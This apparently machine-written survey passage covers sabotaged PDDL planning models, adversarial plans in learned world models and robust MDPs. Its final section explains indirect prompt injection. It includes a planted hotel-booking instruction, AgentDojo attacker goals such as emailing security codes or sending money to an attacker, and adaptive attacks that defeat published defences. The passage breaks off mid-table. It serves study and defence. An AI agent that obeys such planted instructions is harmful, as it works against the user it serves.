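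The newest of the five planners dates from 2018, so these numbers may not hold for current planners. Vallati and Chrpa expect worse slowdowns in real applications, whose models are usually more complex than competition domains, but they did not test any.

### What pruning catches

Planners try to prune useless parts of a model before the search, but most of the tested ones do so only after grounding, the step that writes out every concrete version of every operator. Pruning can remove the unused balls, but the planner has already spent time grounding the actions that involve them. If an operator has three parameters and each has 10% more objects to choose from, grounding produces about a third more versions. In about a quarter of cases, the planners also failed to prune everything they should have.

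In most domains, the planners removed the inapplicable operator with little loss of performance. Gripper was the exception because four of the five planners did not detect that a ball cannot be both in a gripper and in a room. Madagascar detected this and pruned every version of the operator, but the extra work before the search took so much time and memory that Madagascar still solved 30% fewer instances.

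Pruning of this kind cannot remove the vanishing drop, because the robot in the model can take that action. The planner has to detect that the action leads to a dead end. This is easy to detect when a single ball is lost, since no remaining action can give the ball a location. But the planner first has to generate the state in which the ball is gone, and it may do so again in every situation where the robot is holding a ball.

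Merging the operator with a move increases the number of actions further. With eight rooms and many balls, the merged operator has about four times as many versions as the pick-up and drop operators combined, so the total number of actions grows about fivefold. In the Gripper tests, it grew by a factor of 4.5 to 5.7. However, the number of actions is a poor guide to the delay. In Spanner, LAMA considered 6.4 times as many actions but took only 1.4 times as long.

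Better preprocessing would help, but a quick test cannot catch every operator that can never apply. Checking whether an operator can ever apply means checking whether any sequence of actions makes its preconditions true, which is itself a planning task. Vallati and Chrpa mention DISCOPLAN, a program from 2000 that finds facts that hold in every reachable state, and note that most ready-to-use planners do not use such techniques.

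### The same damage by accident

An engineer who copies the drop operator to write a variant, deletes one effect and is then interrupted leaves behind the same file the attacker would have written. Vallati and Chrpa use the attacker as a narrative device. By asking which edits are hardest to notice, they find the mistakes that engineers are most likely to overlook. They compare these mistakes to what the computer scientist Fred Brooks called accidental complexity, difficulty that comes from how people write a program rather than from the problem it solves.

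The attacker's version is still worse than the typical accident, because she chooses the most harmful operator and puts it at the top of the file. In Barman, Vallati and Chrpa also tried a simpler operator, made only by removing the effect that achieves the goal. It made LPG 2.3 times slower and LAMA 1.3 times slower, compared with 6.4 and 2.1 times for the merged operator. An engineer's half-finished copy would look more like the simpler operator.

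Such accidents could do harm that nobody notices. A company that tries automated planning with a badly written model may conclude that planners are too slow for its problem. Because the plans are correct, it has no reason to suspect the model.

### Models written by language models

Language models now write many PDDL files, so it has become more important to know which problems checks can find. Most of the models' known errors change which plans work, unlike the attacker's edits.

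Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, had language models turn English descriptions into problem files for a given domain file. A program accepted a file only if it could be parsed, it matched the domain, a planner found a plan that VAL confirmed, and a second language model judged the file faithful to the description. Otherwise the first model received the reasons for the rejection and could try again, up to three attempts in all. Afterwards Rosa and colleagues compared the files with reference files.

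Some of the descriptions came from Planetarium, a benchmark for this kind of translation. Others were for tasks with durations or numbers, such as fuel levels. The table shows the results when the model was given no worked example.

| Model | Planetarium: accepted | Planetarium: same meaning as reference | Planetarium: same contents as reference | Durations and numbers: accepted | Durations and numbers: same contents as reference |
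|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50% | 27% | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 93% | 81% | 98% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 77% | 93% | 25% |

"Same contents" means that the objects, initial facts, goals and the quantity to optimise all match after any renaming of objects. On Planetarium, nearly a quarter of the files by Claude Opus 4.7 fail that test even though they all mean the same as the reference, so a mismatch does not prove an error. Rosa and colleagues had no test of meaning for the tasks with durations and numbers, so we cannot tell how many of the accepted files were wrong.

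Older figures for Planetarium are much lower. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, still reports that 24.8% to 34.2% of files have the correct meaning. GPT-4.1 mini falls within that range, but the two stronger models score far above it, at least on these samples of about 60 descriptions from three domains.

Writing the domain file is harder. Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu found in *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models* that about 93% of the domain files from the two best methods parsed after up to three corrections. The files' effects scored about 70 out of 100 for how well they matched the reference, and their preconditions only about 64. People who describe an action usually mention what it does and leave its preconditions implicit.

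Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues wrote 24 new domains for *ALPSBench* so that the models could not have memorised them. On the 16 domains where they could test equivalence, the best of nine models produced five equivalent domain files. On the eight hardest domains, the most common discrepancy was a file that allowed too much, often because it lacked preconditions. The newest model tested was GPT-5 mini, so current models may do better.

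These studies measure whether a generated file is valid and how well it matches a reference, but not how much it slows a planner. They therefore do not show how often language models write correct files that make planning slow. Leftover objects and half-finished operators seem fairly likely when a language model revises a file several times, but this is a guess.

### Which checks would find the edit

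A plan-equivalent edit by definition doesn't change which plans solve the task, so a check that considers only those plans cannot detect it. This rules out most of the available tools. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models (2026)* relies on planners to expose errors that make a task invalid or unsolvable, but plan-equivalent edits leave the task valid and solvable.

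Repair tools have the same limitation. The symbolic algorithm that Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher used as a baseline looks for repairs only after a test plan has failed, and no test plan fails here. *Told You That Will Not Work* (Lin, Grastien and colleagues, 2025) corrects domains using counter-example plans, which should fail, but these still fail after the edit. *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL* (Sheng and Bercher) replaces finite lists of plans with conditions in temporal logic, which can describe infinitely many plans. If these conditions concern only which plans are solutions, an equivalent edited model satisfies the same conditions as the original.

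Comparing plans against a trusted reference model does not detect an edit that slows the planner but leaves the same plans valid. The test in *ALPSBench* takes up to 100 plans from each of two domain files and checks whether they also work in the other. Such an edit passes however many plans the test uses. The test comes from *Large Language Models as Planning Domain Generators (2024)*, which argued that automatic evaluation needs a vetted reference.

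*D-VAL* (Shrinah, Long and Eder, 2021) compares the operators instead. Its program tests whether two domain files can solve the same problems, possibly with different plans. It first removes every operator whose effects a sequence of other operators can reproduce, then tries to match the remaining operators. It would probably detect the vanishing drop, since no sequence of original operators makes a ball disappear. It does not read problem files, so it would miss the unused ball, and it does not cover invalid operators.

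| Check | Unused ball | Inapplicable operator | Vanishing ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing and checking types | no | no | no |
| Planning, then validating the plan | only if the planner runs out of time | only if the planner runs out of time | only if the planner runs out of time |
| Test plans that should work or fail | no | no | no |
| Swapping plans with a reference domain | no | no | no |
| Comparing contents with a reference problem | yes | no | no |
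| D-VAL with a reference domain | no | out of scope | probably |
| Tests for the three patterns | yes | if it recognises the mutex | yes |
| Comparison with an approved copy | yes | yes | yes |

The tests for the three patterns follow from Vallati and Chrpa's conditions and need no reference for comparison. A short program could list every object that appears in no initial fact and no goal, every operator with two mutex preconditions, and every operator that can leave a ball neither in a hand nor in a room. Some entries would be false alarms, because an unaltered Gripper file may contain a room that neither the initial state nor the goal mentions. An attacker who knows the tests can also look for an edit that fits none of the patterns.

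A language model could also read the file and look for anything odd. Rosa and colleagues' critic would probably not reject a file over an unused ball, because it is instructed not to reject files for redundant facts alone. The critic was also not very reliable. In a manual audit of 24 files, 9 of the 12 it accepted were faithful to the description, but so were 8 of the 12 it rejected.

The vanishing drop is missing an effect, which is a difficult kind of fault for language models to identify. In tests by Tantakoun and colleagues, models correctly named the fact missing from an action 45% of the time on average, compared with 55% for a fact that did not belong there. With yes-or-no questions, the models also reported an error in 29% of the correct actions, so we should expect about three false alarms in a file with ten correct operators. Stronger models may be better at this. In Karimi Bavandpour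 and Bercher's tests, GLM 5.2 was given only the damaged domain file, without test plans, and its repairs still matched the injected errors with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Its natural repair for the vanishing drop would be to restore the missing effect, which would make the operator a harmless copy of the ordinary drop.

Checking records of past plans is an easier way to look for operators to delete. An operator that no solution can contain will never appear in the records, and a program that learns its model from past executions would never learn it. But an operator for putting out a fire may not appear either, so a person has to decide which unused operators to delete.

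Methods for planning with an incomplete model typically look for plans that still work if some preconditions or effects turn out to be different. They do not solve the problem, because they protect against plans that fail when executed, and every plan here succeeds if it arrives in time.

### Would it help to model the attacker?

In the earlier cases, a planner did better once its model included the opponent's moves. Here the attacker has finished before the planner starts, and she has changed only the planner's model, not the world. Listing her possible edits as actions would give the planner nothing to respond to and would make the file even longer. The fastest way to solve $Q$ is the same whether an attacker or a careless engineer wrote it.

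Thinking about the attacker can still help the person who chooses the planner. An attacker can do the most damage with her edit if she knows which planner will read the file. In the Gripper table, the vanishing ball raises LPG's average time from about 3 seconds to about 107. If all five planners ran at once on separate processors and the first plan counted, Madagascar would finish in about 24 seconds on the instances it still solves, making the slowdown roughly 8-fold instead of 34-fold. This estimate is rough because each average covers different instances. Vallati and Chrpa did not test such combinations, but they expect them to suffer about as much as single planners.

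Shuffling the operators before the search would also prevent an attacker from exploiting the top position in the file. Both measures make the system harder to target, as the planner's random choices do in the robber game. They also help against an engineer's accidental mistakes, which is a reason to adopt them even if no one expects an attack.

Vallati and Chrpa's conclusion that only more robust planners can help seems too strong, since comparing the domain file with an approved copy would reveal every change to it without any change to the planner. Problem files are harder to protect this way because each new task needs a new one, but recording which person or program added each object would help.

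The likely cause does matter for this last kind of remedy. A digital signature protects against tampering by showing that nobody has altered a file since an engineer approved it. But if the engineer herself left the half-finished copy of the drop operator in the file, the signature will be valid and the planner will be just as slow.

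## Wrong models without an enemy

An engineer who suspects a mistake in a domain file can read the file or compare it with an approved copy. A model that a neural network has learned from video is much harder to check, because it consists of millions of numbers. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran planners on several such models and executed the plans from every stage of the search. The search often found a plan that worked and then replaced it with one that failed, even though there was no opponent and nobody had tampered with the model.

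The models in these experiments are latent world models, which turn each camera image into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predict how a sequence of actions will change it. The planner receives an image of the goal and searches for the actions whose predicted final state is closest to the goal image's latent state. This distance is called the plan's predicted cost.

Most of the experiments used a planner called the cross-entropy method (CEM):

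1. Draw 300 action sequences at random.
2. Use the model to predict the cost of each.
3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest predicted cost.
4. Draw the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30, and repeat.

After 30 iterations, the planner returns the mean of the last distribution as its plan.

### More search, worse plans

In a task called Wall, an agent has to go through a door into another room. Tian and colleagues ran CEM on 148 such problems. Plans from 11 iterations solved 56% of them, plans from the usual 30 solved 39%, and plans from 60 solved 28%. The predicted cost kept falling while the true cost rose.

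As Tian and colleagues explain, a low predicted cost may reflect either a good plan or an error in the model. Suppose the model correctly predicts a cost of 2 for a good plan but mistakenly predicts a cost of 1 for one in a hundred bad plans. A search has about a 10% chance of finding one of these mistakes if it tries 10 bad plans, and a 95% chance if it tries 300. A search that finds one ranks it above the good plan. The measurements on Wall fit this explanation. On average, 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans carried over to their true costs at iteration 10, but only 44% did at iteration 20.

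KataGo's search can reach the real end of the game, but CEM searches only within the learned model, so a longer search gives it more chances to find the model's errors. CEM's own search leads it to those errors, whereas KataGo needed an opponent to steer it into positions it misjudged.

Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when executed. To measure how often a planner ends with such a plan, they execute its current plan after every iteration and count the problems it solves at least once. The adversarial rate is the share of these problems on which the final plan fails. On Wall, CEM solved 122 problems at some iteration, but its final plans failed on 64 of them, a rate of 52%.

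This rate also counts plans that succeeded by chance at a single iteration, so it can overstate the decline. With a robot arm that moves a cube, CEM's adversarial rate was 16%, but its success rate fell only from 68% at its best iteration to 64% at the end. The decline on Wall is too large for chance successes to explain.

Simple remedies did not solve the problem. Some of the bad plans used larger actions than any in the training data, so Tian and colleagues limited action size. This lowered the adversarial rate on Wall to 37% but left it at 16% for the cube, where nearly all actions were already within the normal range. They also tried to recognise bad plans from the model's predictions. The predicted cost was almost useless because the search had made it low for good and bad plans alike. Methods for detecting unusual predicted states did little better, because the model predicted an ordinary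 future for the plans that failed.

### Reading the actions back

Their own remedy, the round-trip check, tests whether a plan's actions match the changes that the model predicts. The models predict one latent state for every block of five actions. A small second network learns from real recordings to infer a block's actions from the states before and after it. It cannot recover the individual actions, since moving 2 units and then 3 leads to the same place as moving 3 and then 2, but it can often recover their sum.

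The planner compares this sum with the sum of the actions it has planned. If a block's actions add up to 10 but the predicted states suggest a total of 6, the squared difference is 16. The average over all blocks is the residual $r(a)$ of plan $a$, and the planner then minimizes

$$\tilde c(a) = \hat c(a) + \beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(r)}\,r(a),$$

where $\hat c$ is the predicted cost and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over the current candidates. The ratio puts the two terms on the same scale, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the check. The check does not have to identify every bad plan. It only has to penalise bad plans by more than the model wrongly favours them.

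The table shows all thirteen combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested. For MPPI, another widely used planner, the success rates and the counts come from slightly different versions of the plan.

| World model | Task | Planner | Solved at some point | Lost by the end | Adversarial rate | Final success | Final success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% | 24% | 55% |
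| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 122 | 64 | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM | Reacher | CEM | 137 | 64 | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM | Cube | MPPI | 151 | 25 | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM | Cube | CEM | 152 | 25 | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 104 | 15 | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWM | PushT | CEM | 178 | 15 | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | CEM | 165 | 12 | 7% | 77% | 81% |
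| LeWM | TwoRoom | MPPI | 185 | 13 | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM | PushT | CEM | 48 | 3 | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM | PushT | CEM | 46 | 0 | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 50 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The check improved all seven combinations with an adversarial rate of 14% or more, and five of those gains were statistically significant. The gain was small in Reacher, where the actions are forces on the joints of an arm and their sum is less useful for predicting where the arm ends up. Success fell in five of the other six combinations. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the adversarial rate first and not adding the check to planners with a low rate. Measuring it requires executing many plans from the same starting point, which is easy in a simulator but slow with a real robot.

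These success rates are for a robot that carries out its whole plan without observing the results along the way. If it can observe the result and plan a second time, it recovers from many failures. With this second plan, CEM solved 88% of the Wall problems without the check and 89% with it. On the cube problems, the check still raised success from 70% to 81%.

### A labelling mistake

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to the training data. Each unit of action moves the agent two units in the video frames but only one in the stored position labels. The model learned both, so it underestimates by half how far an action moves the agent's position. The adversarial plans exploit this error with actions that are too large. After the model was retrained on corrected labels, CEM solved 82% of the problems, and its adversarial rate fell to 5%.

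This flaw was unintentional, and prediction error on held-out data, the usual measure, looked normal. An attacker could also plant a flaw, and *When the World Lies* (2026) describes such attacks on the same kind of model.

### Planning against the worst model

The round-trip check makes the search less likely to exploit an error in the model. An older approach accounts for possible errors from the start by planning with a set of models and choosing the plan with the best worst case across the set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces the idea to 1973. Two articles later turned it into a practical method, one by Iyengar (2005) and the other, *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, by Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005).

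In a Markov decision process (MDP), an action $a$ in state $s$ has a cost $c(s,a)$ and leads to each possible next state with a certain probability. The planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected total cost, where a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 gives later costs less weight. In practice, someone has to estimate the probabilities from data, and the best policy can be very sensitive to errors in them. A robust MDP therefore replaces each probability distribution with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of plausible distributions. The worst-case cost $v(s)$ of starting in state $s$ then satisfies the robust Bellman equation

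$$v(s) = \min_a \Big[ c(s,a) + \gamma \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,v(s') \Big].$$

In the ordinary Bellman equation, $p$ is a single known distribution and there is no maximum. A program can solve the robust version by starting with any guess for $v$ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ it falls below 1% of its initial size after 44 rounds.

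Suppose a safe road costs 6, while a risky road costs 3 with probability $p$ and 11 otherwise. The expected cost of the risky road is

$$3p + 11(1-p) = 11 - 8p.$$

If $p$ is 0.9, the risky road's expected cost is 3.8, so an ordinary planner takes it. But if $p$ is known only to lie between 0.6 and 0.95, the worst case is $p = 0.6$, where the expected cost is 6.2, so a robust planner takes the safe road.

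The computation treats the unknown probabilities as the choice of an opponent, which the literature calls nature. Nature picks the probabilities that are worst for the planner, so this is a zero-sum game and the robust policy is a minimax strategy, like the robot's choice between two doors. The opponent is imaginary, but a plan that limits the loss under the worst probabilities in the set also limits it under any accidental error in the set.

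### What nature may choose

The robust Bellman equation works only if nature can choose the probabilities for each state independently of those for other states. This property is called rectangularity, because a set of independent choices forms a box. In *Robust dynamic programming*, the technical report behind the 2005 article, Iyengar (2002) calls it "a sort of independence assumption" and admits that it is not always appropriate.

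Two versions are common. In an sa-rectangular set, nature also chooses separately for every action, as in the equation above. In an s-rectangular set, a single choice can cover all the actions in a state. Suppose a northern road is quick with probability $p$ and a southern road is quick with probability $1-p$, where $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1. A quick trip costs 3 and a slow one 11. If nature chooses separately for each road, it makes both slow, and the cost is 11 whatever the planner does. If one value of $p$ covers both roads, the planner can pick a road by tossing a coin, which gives an expected cost of 7 for every $p$. Randomising can therefore help with an s-rectangular set, but the planner needs only a fixed action in each state when the set is sa-rectangular.

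Nilim and El Ghaoui show in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that, for sa-rectangular sets, it makes no difference whether the planner or nature moves first. The order mattered in the two-door game because the opponent could obstruct only one door. Here nature can choose a separate response to each action, so it loses nothing by committing to all of them in advance.

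Independence can make the planner too pessimistic. Suppose a route has two stretches, a mountain road that is quick in dry weather and a river crossing that is quick in wet weather. Again, a quick stretch costs 3 and a slow one costs 11. If $p$ is the probability of dry weather, the expected costs are $11 - 8p$ for the mountain and $3 + 8p$ for the river, which add up to 14 for every $p$. But if $p$ can be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.95 and the set is rectangular, the worst case combines 0.6 for the mountain with 0.95 for the river. Its cost is 6.2 + 10.6 = 16.8, so the planner will prefer another route that costs 15, even though the first route's true expected cost is 14.

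Without rectangularity, however, even computing the worst case of a fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément gives a proof in which a traveller earns a reward for each visit to a home town, and nature chooses the probabilities of moving between towns under a constraint that links the choices across towns. The traveller earns least if nature can send them through every other town exactly once before they return home. Computing the worst case therefore requires deciding whether such a tour exists, which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

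Some sets lie between these extremes. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) links the probabilities in different states through shared factors and can still compute the best robust policy. Its policies did better than those for an s-rectangular set, in the worst case and under the estimated model. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues that one known hardness proof does not apply to its non-rectangular sets, because that proof requires very large uncertainty.

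### Solving robust problems as games

The connection with games is exact enough for programs to use. An sa-rectangular robust MDP becomes a turn-based stochastic game when we add a state for every state-action pair. For example, after the planner chooses the risky road, the game enters the state "on the risky road", where nature chooses $p$. Each step of the MDP now takes two moves, so the discount factor per move is $\sqrt{\gamma}$. An s-rectangular problem with a convex set (one that contains every mixture of its members) becomes a game with simultaneous moves.

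*Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) solves robust MDPs by reducing them to turn-based games. It also proves that for a large class of problems, nature gains nothing from changing the probabilities over time. Conversely, according to *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025), every finite stochastic game gives rise to an s-rectangular robust MDP, in which the opponent's mixed strategies become nature's choices of probabilities. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) presents an equivalence with games that also covers problems where the planner sees only part of the state.

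Because of this connection, results about games can carry over to model errors. Game theorists have studied long-run average payoffs since the 1950s, and Grand-Clément uses one of their results to show that in an sa-rectangular problem with finitely many models, a fixed action in each state is enough to achieve the best average reward. But a famous theorem about games with simultaneous moves doesn't carry over, because it assumes both players can react to the whole history of play, whereas nature in a robust MDP must fix its probabilities in advance.

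A planner can also face an opponent and an uncertain model at once. *Roping in Uncertainty* (2024) studies robust Markov games, which combine several players with a set of possible models. Each player looks for the best response to the others' policies under the worst model in the set.

The worst case can hide the difference between an error and an opponent. Suppose that in the example with the northern and southern roads, $p$ is either 0 or 1, so one road is always quick and the other always slow. On the first day, the planner can only toss a coin, and the expected cost is 7. If $p$ is a fixed fact that the map left out, the planner knows the quick road after one trip, and the cost falls to 3 a day. If an opponent chooses $p$ anew every night, the expected cost stays at 7 a day. Grand-Clément uses a similar example to show that the best policy may have to remember past trips. But if the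 set also contains every value between 0 and 1, $p$ could be fixed at 1/2, and the planner would learn nothing useful from past trips. The worst case is then 7 a day for both the fixed error and the opponent, even though a real fixed error might be easy to discover.

### The price of caution

In the example with the safe and the risky road, the robust planner takes the safe road, at a cost of 6 per trip. If the true $p$ is 0.9, the risky road would cost 3.8 on average, or 2.2 less. A planner that considered every value of $p$ from 0.6 to 0.95 equally likely would expect the risky road to cost 4.8 and would take it. This is a reasonable choice for a courier who makes the trip every day and cares about the average cost, if nobody is trying to stop him. If a robber could influence $p$, the courier would need to plan for the worst case.

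A better choice of set can reduce the excess caution. Nilim and El Ghaoui warn that giving each probability its own interval can lead to very conservative policies. If a trip can go wrong in five ways, the worst case can then include high probabilities for all five at once, even if the data make that combination very unlikely. They recommend sets based on likelihood, which contain only distributions that fit the data reasonably well as a whole. Such sets add little computing time, since the number of operations grows only by a logarithmic factor compared with the ordinary Bellman equation.

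### Errors outside the set

A robust policy's guarantee covers only the models in the set. Grand-Clément shows that if a designer builds the set from data so that it contains the true probabilities 95% of the time, the guaranteed worst case also holds at least 95% of the time. An older paper with the same title, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, constructs such sets from a history of observations and lets the designer choose the percentage.

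This does not help if the model has the wrong structure. Suppose the risky road crosses a bridge that may collapse, in which case the trip would cost 50. No value of $p$ describes this, because the model only allows costs of 3 and 11. A wider set would make the planner avoid the risky road more often, but the model would still leave out the bridge.

Learned models can have a similar problem. Tian and colleagues tried a remedy related to uncertainty sets. Five versions of the Wall model each predicted the result of a plan, and the planner penalized the plan when the predictions disagreed. This raised CEM's success rate from 39% to 61%, less than the 76% it reached with the round-trip check. One likely reason is that all five versions had learned from the same wrong position labels, so they could agree on a wrong prediction.

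### Where the set comes from

Suppose the planner has records of ten trips on the risky road, nine of them quick. The estimate of $p$ is then 0.9, but statisticians have several ways of computing a 95% interval around it. Wilson's interval, a common choice, runs from about 0.60 to 0.98, which gives a worst-case cost of 6.23. An interval based on likelihood, like the sets that Nilim and El Ghaoui recommend, runs from about 0.63 to 0.99, which gives a worst-case cost of 5.97. The planner therefore takes the safe road with Wilson's interval and the risky road with the likelihood interval. The choice of method matters less with more data. With 90 quick trips out of 100, Wilson's interval starts at 0.83, and the worst-case cost is 4.4.

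These intervals assume that future trips will resemble the recorded ones. This is often reasonable for ice or traffic, but a robber can stay off the road while the planner collects data and start attacking once the planner relies on that data. The set should therefore describe what the robber is able to do, and records of his past behavior may be of little help in working that out.

Someone who can edit the set can undo the planner's caution. Suppose an attacker changes the range for $p$ from 0.6–0.95 to 0.97–1. The worst-case cost of the risky road now appears to be 11 − 8 × 0.97 = 3.24, so the planner takes that road. The planner solves the robust Bellman equation correctly, but with the wrong set. The harm depends on the true value of $p$.

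| True $p$ | Safe road | Risky road | Effect of the edit on the planner's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 3.8 | 2.2 lower |
| 0.6 | 6 | 6.2 | 0.2 higher |
| 0.3 | 6 | 8.6 | 2.6 higher |

If the original range was correct, the edit can raise the expected cost by at most 0.2, and may lower it. The edit becomes dangerous when the attacker can also act on the road, for instance by blocking it so often that $p$ falls to 0.3. The original range also excluded 0.3, but with that range the planner would have stayed on the safe road.

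The attacker doesn't need access to the set itself if she can edit the trip records. With 130 quick trips and no slow ones, Wilson's interval runs from 0.97 to 1, so deleting the slow trips from a long enough record would have the same effect as changing the set directly. A logging program that discards unusually long trips as faulty measurements would do this by accident.

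## Text planted where a language-model agent will read it

To edit a planner's trip records, an attacker first needs access to them. But some planners take their information from web pages and emails, which outsiders are free to write. A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, such as programs for searching the web, reading email or making payments. It receives a request from a user, calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next call, until it gives a final answer. If $u$ is the request, $a_i$ the agent's $i$th action and $o_i$ the result of that action, the model draws its next action from a distribution that depends on all the text so far:

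$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid u, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_t, o_t).$$

A PDDL planner reads its goal from one part of a file and its facts from another. A language model receives both in a single text, and *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the model has no formal way to tell instructions from data. Someone who writes a page that the agent will read therefore changes both the world and the planner's input.

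### A hotel description addressed to the agent

Suppose a user asks an agent to book the cheapest hotel in York for one night. The agent's search returns the Abbey for 80, the Bridge for 95 and the Castle for 140. The Castle's owner has added a request to its description that any booking agent choose the Castle, whatever the user wanted. If the agent treats this request as part of its instructions, it books the Castle, and the user pays 60 more than necessary.

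This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into material that an agent will read while working for someone else. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model. The owner did not have to break into anything, because he is allowed to edit his own description.

### How AgentDojo counts success

AgentDojo is a set of simulated office and consumer programs in which researchers can test such attacks. Its first version paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment.

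| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs | An attacker goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | Email a security code to the attacker |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | Send money to the attacker's account |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | |

A later version has more than 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

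For each pair, the attacker's text appears somewhere an outsider could plausibly write, such as an incoming email. After the run, a short program inspects the simulated accounts and inboxes to see whether the money was transferred or the message was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this method because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a language model acting as judge. They report the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes correctly during an attack, and the share of pairs in which the attacker succeeds.

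The benchmark's original attack is now too weak to test newer models well. In 2024, it succeeded against GPT-4o in 92% of the Slack pairs. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran it against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, and it succeeded in 0.3% of cases.

### Figures from 2026

Human attackers give a harder test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition supported by AI companies and the British and American government institutes for AI security. A successful attack had to trigger a harmful action and usually also hide it from the user by leaving no sign of it in the agent's final answer. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the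 conversation before they wrote their text, which a real attacker usually cannot, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

A newer benchmark uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. TechFeed attributes it to Anthropic, the security firm Gray Swan and the same two institutes. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

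| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

These are Anthropic's own figures, from July 2026. In a separate test of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios were a random sample of real ones, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%. Safeguards outside the model can also greatly reduce the success rate of attacks. For Opus 4.8, they lowered the rate per attempt in the browser from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*.

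The number of attempts affects these rates more than it may seem. On an older benchmark, a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and a hundred attempts 63%, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts had been independent, a hundred of them would have succeeded with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.047)^{100} \approx 0.99.$$

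The lower measured figure suggests that nearly every attempt fails in some scenarios, while in others an attack succeeds within a few tries. An attacker who can choose the scenario will look for the second kind, as KataGo's opponents looked for rings.

### The attacker moves second

A low attack success rate on a fixed collection of attacks shows only that the defence stops those attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who could adapt. Most of the defences had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero. They wrote a program that proposes attack texts, scores the results and varies the best texts. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

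This attacker had a lot of computing power and sometimes saw the confidence score of the filter he was trying to pass. The attacker in Ma and colleagues' tests has far fewer resources. He doesn't know which defence the agent uses, and he sees only how often his text succeeds. A language model suggests an improved text six times. Each text also has to work for several user requests, since a real attacker doesn't know what the user will ask.

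| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks which text to trust | as low as 1% | above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Prompt sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the outside text | as low as 1% | above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| MetaSecAlign | trains the model on attacks | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard | filters suspicious text | 0% | 28.0% | Ma and colleagues |
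| DataFilter | filters suspicious text | 12.6% | 33.4% | Ma and colleagues |
| ProtectAI | filters suspicious text | 7.2% | 15.4% | Ma and colleagues |
| DRIFT | limits the agent's tool calls to a plan | 2.6% | 6.4% | Ma and colleagues |

Ma and colleagues' figures in the table are for GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. The change from the fixed to the adaptive attack is more useful. Nasr and colleagues used a stronger attacker and raised the success rate against PIGuard to 71%.

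The order of moves explains the difference. Suppose an email service must choose between two filters, and an attacker can phrase his text in three ways. The entries are the attacker's success rates in percent.

| | Phrasing in the old test | Second phrasing | Third phrasing |
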